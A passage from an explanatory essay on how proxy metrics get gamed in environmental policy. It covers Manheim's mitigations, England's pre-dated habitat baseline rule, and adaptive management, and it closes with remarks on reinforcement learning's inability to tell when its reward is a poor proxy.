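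A lottery also makes honest developers' income unpredictable, and Manheim notes that it can seem unfair and weaken motivation. In this case the registry could average the ten baselines instead, which would cut the standard deviation of the error from 0.5 to 0.16 points and remove the need for a random draw.

**Diversification.** Several metrics are harder to game than one, and adding objectives helped the simulated planners. But designers have to work out how people could game each new metric, and extra metrics don't help if the same trick works on all of them. Manheim's example is a school that tests more subjects while its students cheat on every test. Similarly, if a forest's carbon, species and water scores all depend on the same baseline, a developer could inflate all three by overstating the threat to the forest.

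**Limiting maximisation.** A payment for reaching a standard puts less pressure on a metric than a payment for every extra point. But the standard can itself become a target. Manheim gives the example of airlines that scheduled crews as close to the legal maximum working hours as they could, so the limit may have increased the hours crews worked.

Manheim also recommends imagining how people could game a metric before adopting it, and reviewing it at fixed dates afterwards. If Verra's older methods had gone through the first step, someone might have noticed that developers could choose their own reference regions.

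### A baseline set before the law

English planning law blocks one way of gaming its habitat target. Many building projects in England must end with a habitat score at least 10% higher than the site had before construction. A developer could otherwise save money by clearing the site before the survey. Clearing a site worth 10 units down to 2 would reduce the required final score from 11 units to 2.2.

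The law removes this advantage. If someone has lowered the site's score since 30 January 2020 without planning permission, the planning authority uses the score from just before the damage, so the developer must still provide 11 units. Nobody needs to prove that the developer meant to cheat. The government introduced the bill in Parliament on that date, so owners had little chance to clear land in response to the details. A deforestation baseline drawn from recent clearing can lack this protection.

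The rule addresses metric manipulation, a causal failure brought about by an adversary. Applying it takes extra work, because a surveyor has to reconstruct what was on a bulldozed site from aerial photographs and old records. It does nothing about errors in the score itself, or about a developer who promises a new meadow and never maintains it.

### Learning that a proxy has failed

Adaptive management means running a policy in a way that also shows whether it works. In the formal version, managers start with several models of the system and a probability for each. They act, monitor what happens, raise the probability of the models that predicted it, and choose the next action.

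Suppose managers give equal odds to two models of a river. In one, hatchery fish that spawn in the wild rebuild the wild run, and in the other they don't. Both predict that releases will raise the count at the dam, so the count could rise for fifty years without changing the odds. Now suppose the managers also identify fish of wild ancestry, and that the wild run would grow in 70% of generations if the first model is true and in 30% if the second is. Three generations of growth in a row would raise the probability of the first model to 93%. At four years per generation, that would take 12 years.

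Adaptive management can therefore expose a causal failure, but only if somebody measures the goal and one of the models allows for the failure. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes three American programmes that show how hard this is. On the Tallapoosa River, managers tried for almost a decade to find the best water releases from a dam. They modelled a species-rich river with only three states and four release patterns, and the best strategy is still in dispute. A plan for horseshoe crabs and the shorebirds that depend on them compared only two models. The federal programme for duck hunting has updated its models since 1995, but they leave out climate change and are becoming less reliable as a result.

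All three learned passively, by choosing whatever looked best and updating from the results. Managers would learn more by deliberately varying the policy between similar places, for example by stopping hatchery releases in some rivers, but they would have to accept that the policy in some places may be worse.

Chapman and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning could help where managers can't write down the right set of models, since a program can learn from millions of simulated attempts. They add that programs trained in one environment rarely cope with even small changes to it, and that people still have to define the reward. A program that learns only from its reward can't detect that the reward is a bad proxy.

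The agency using such a program would have to spend part of its budget measuring the goal at a sample of sites, including some the program rejected. Surveying only the chosen sites could show that they fell short of their scores, but not whether the rejected ones would have been better.
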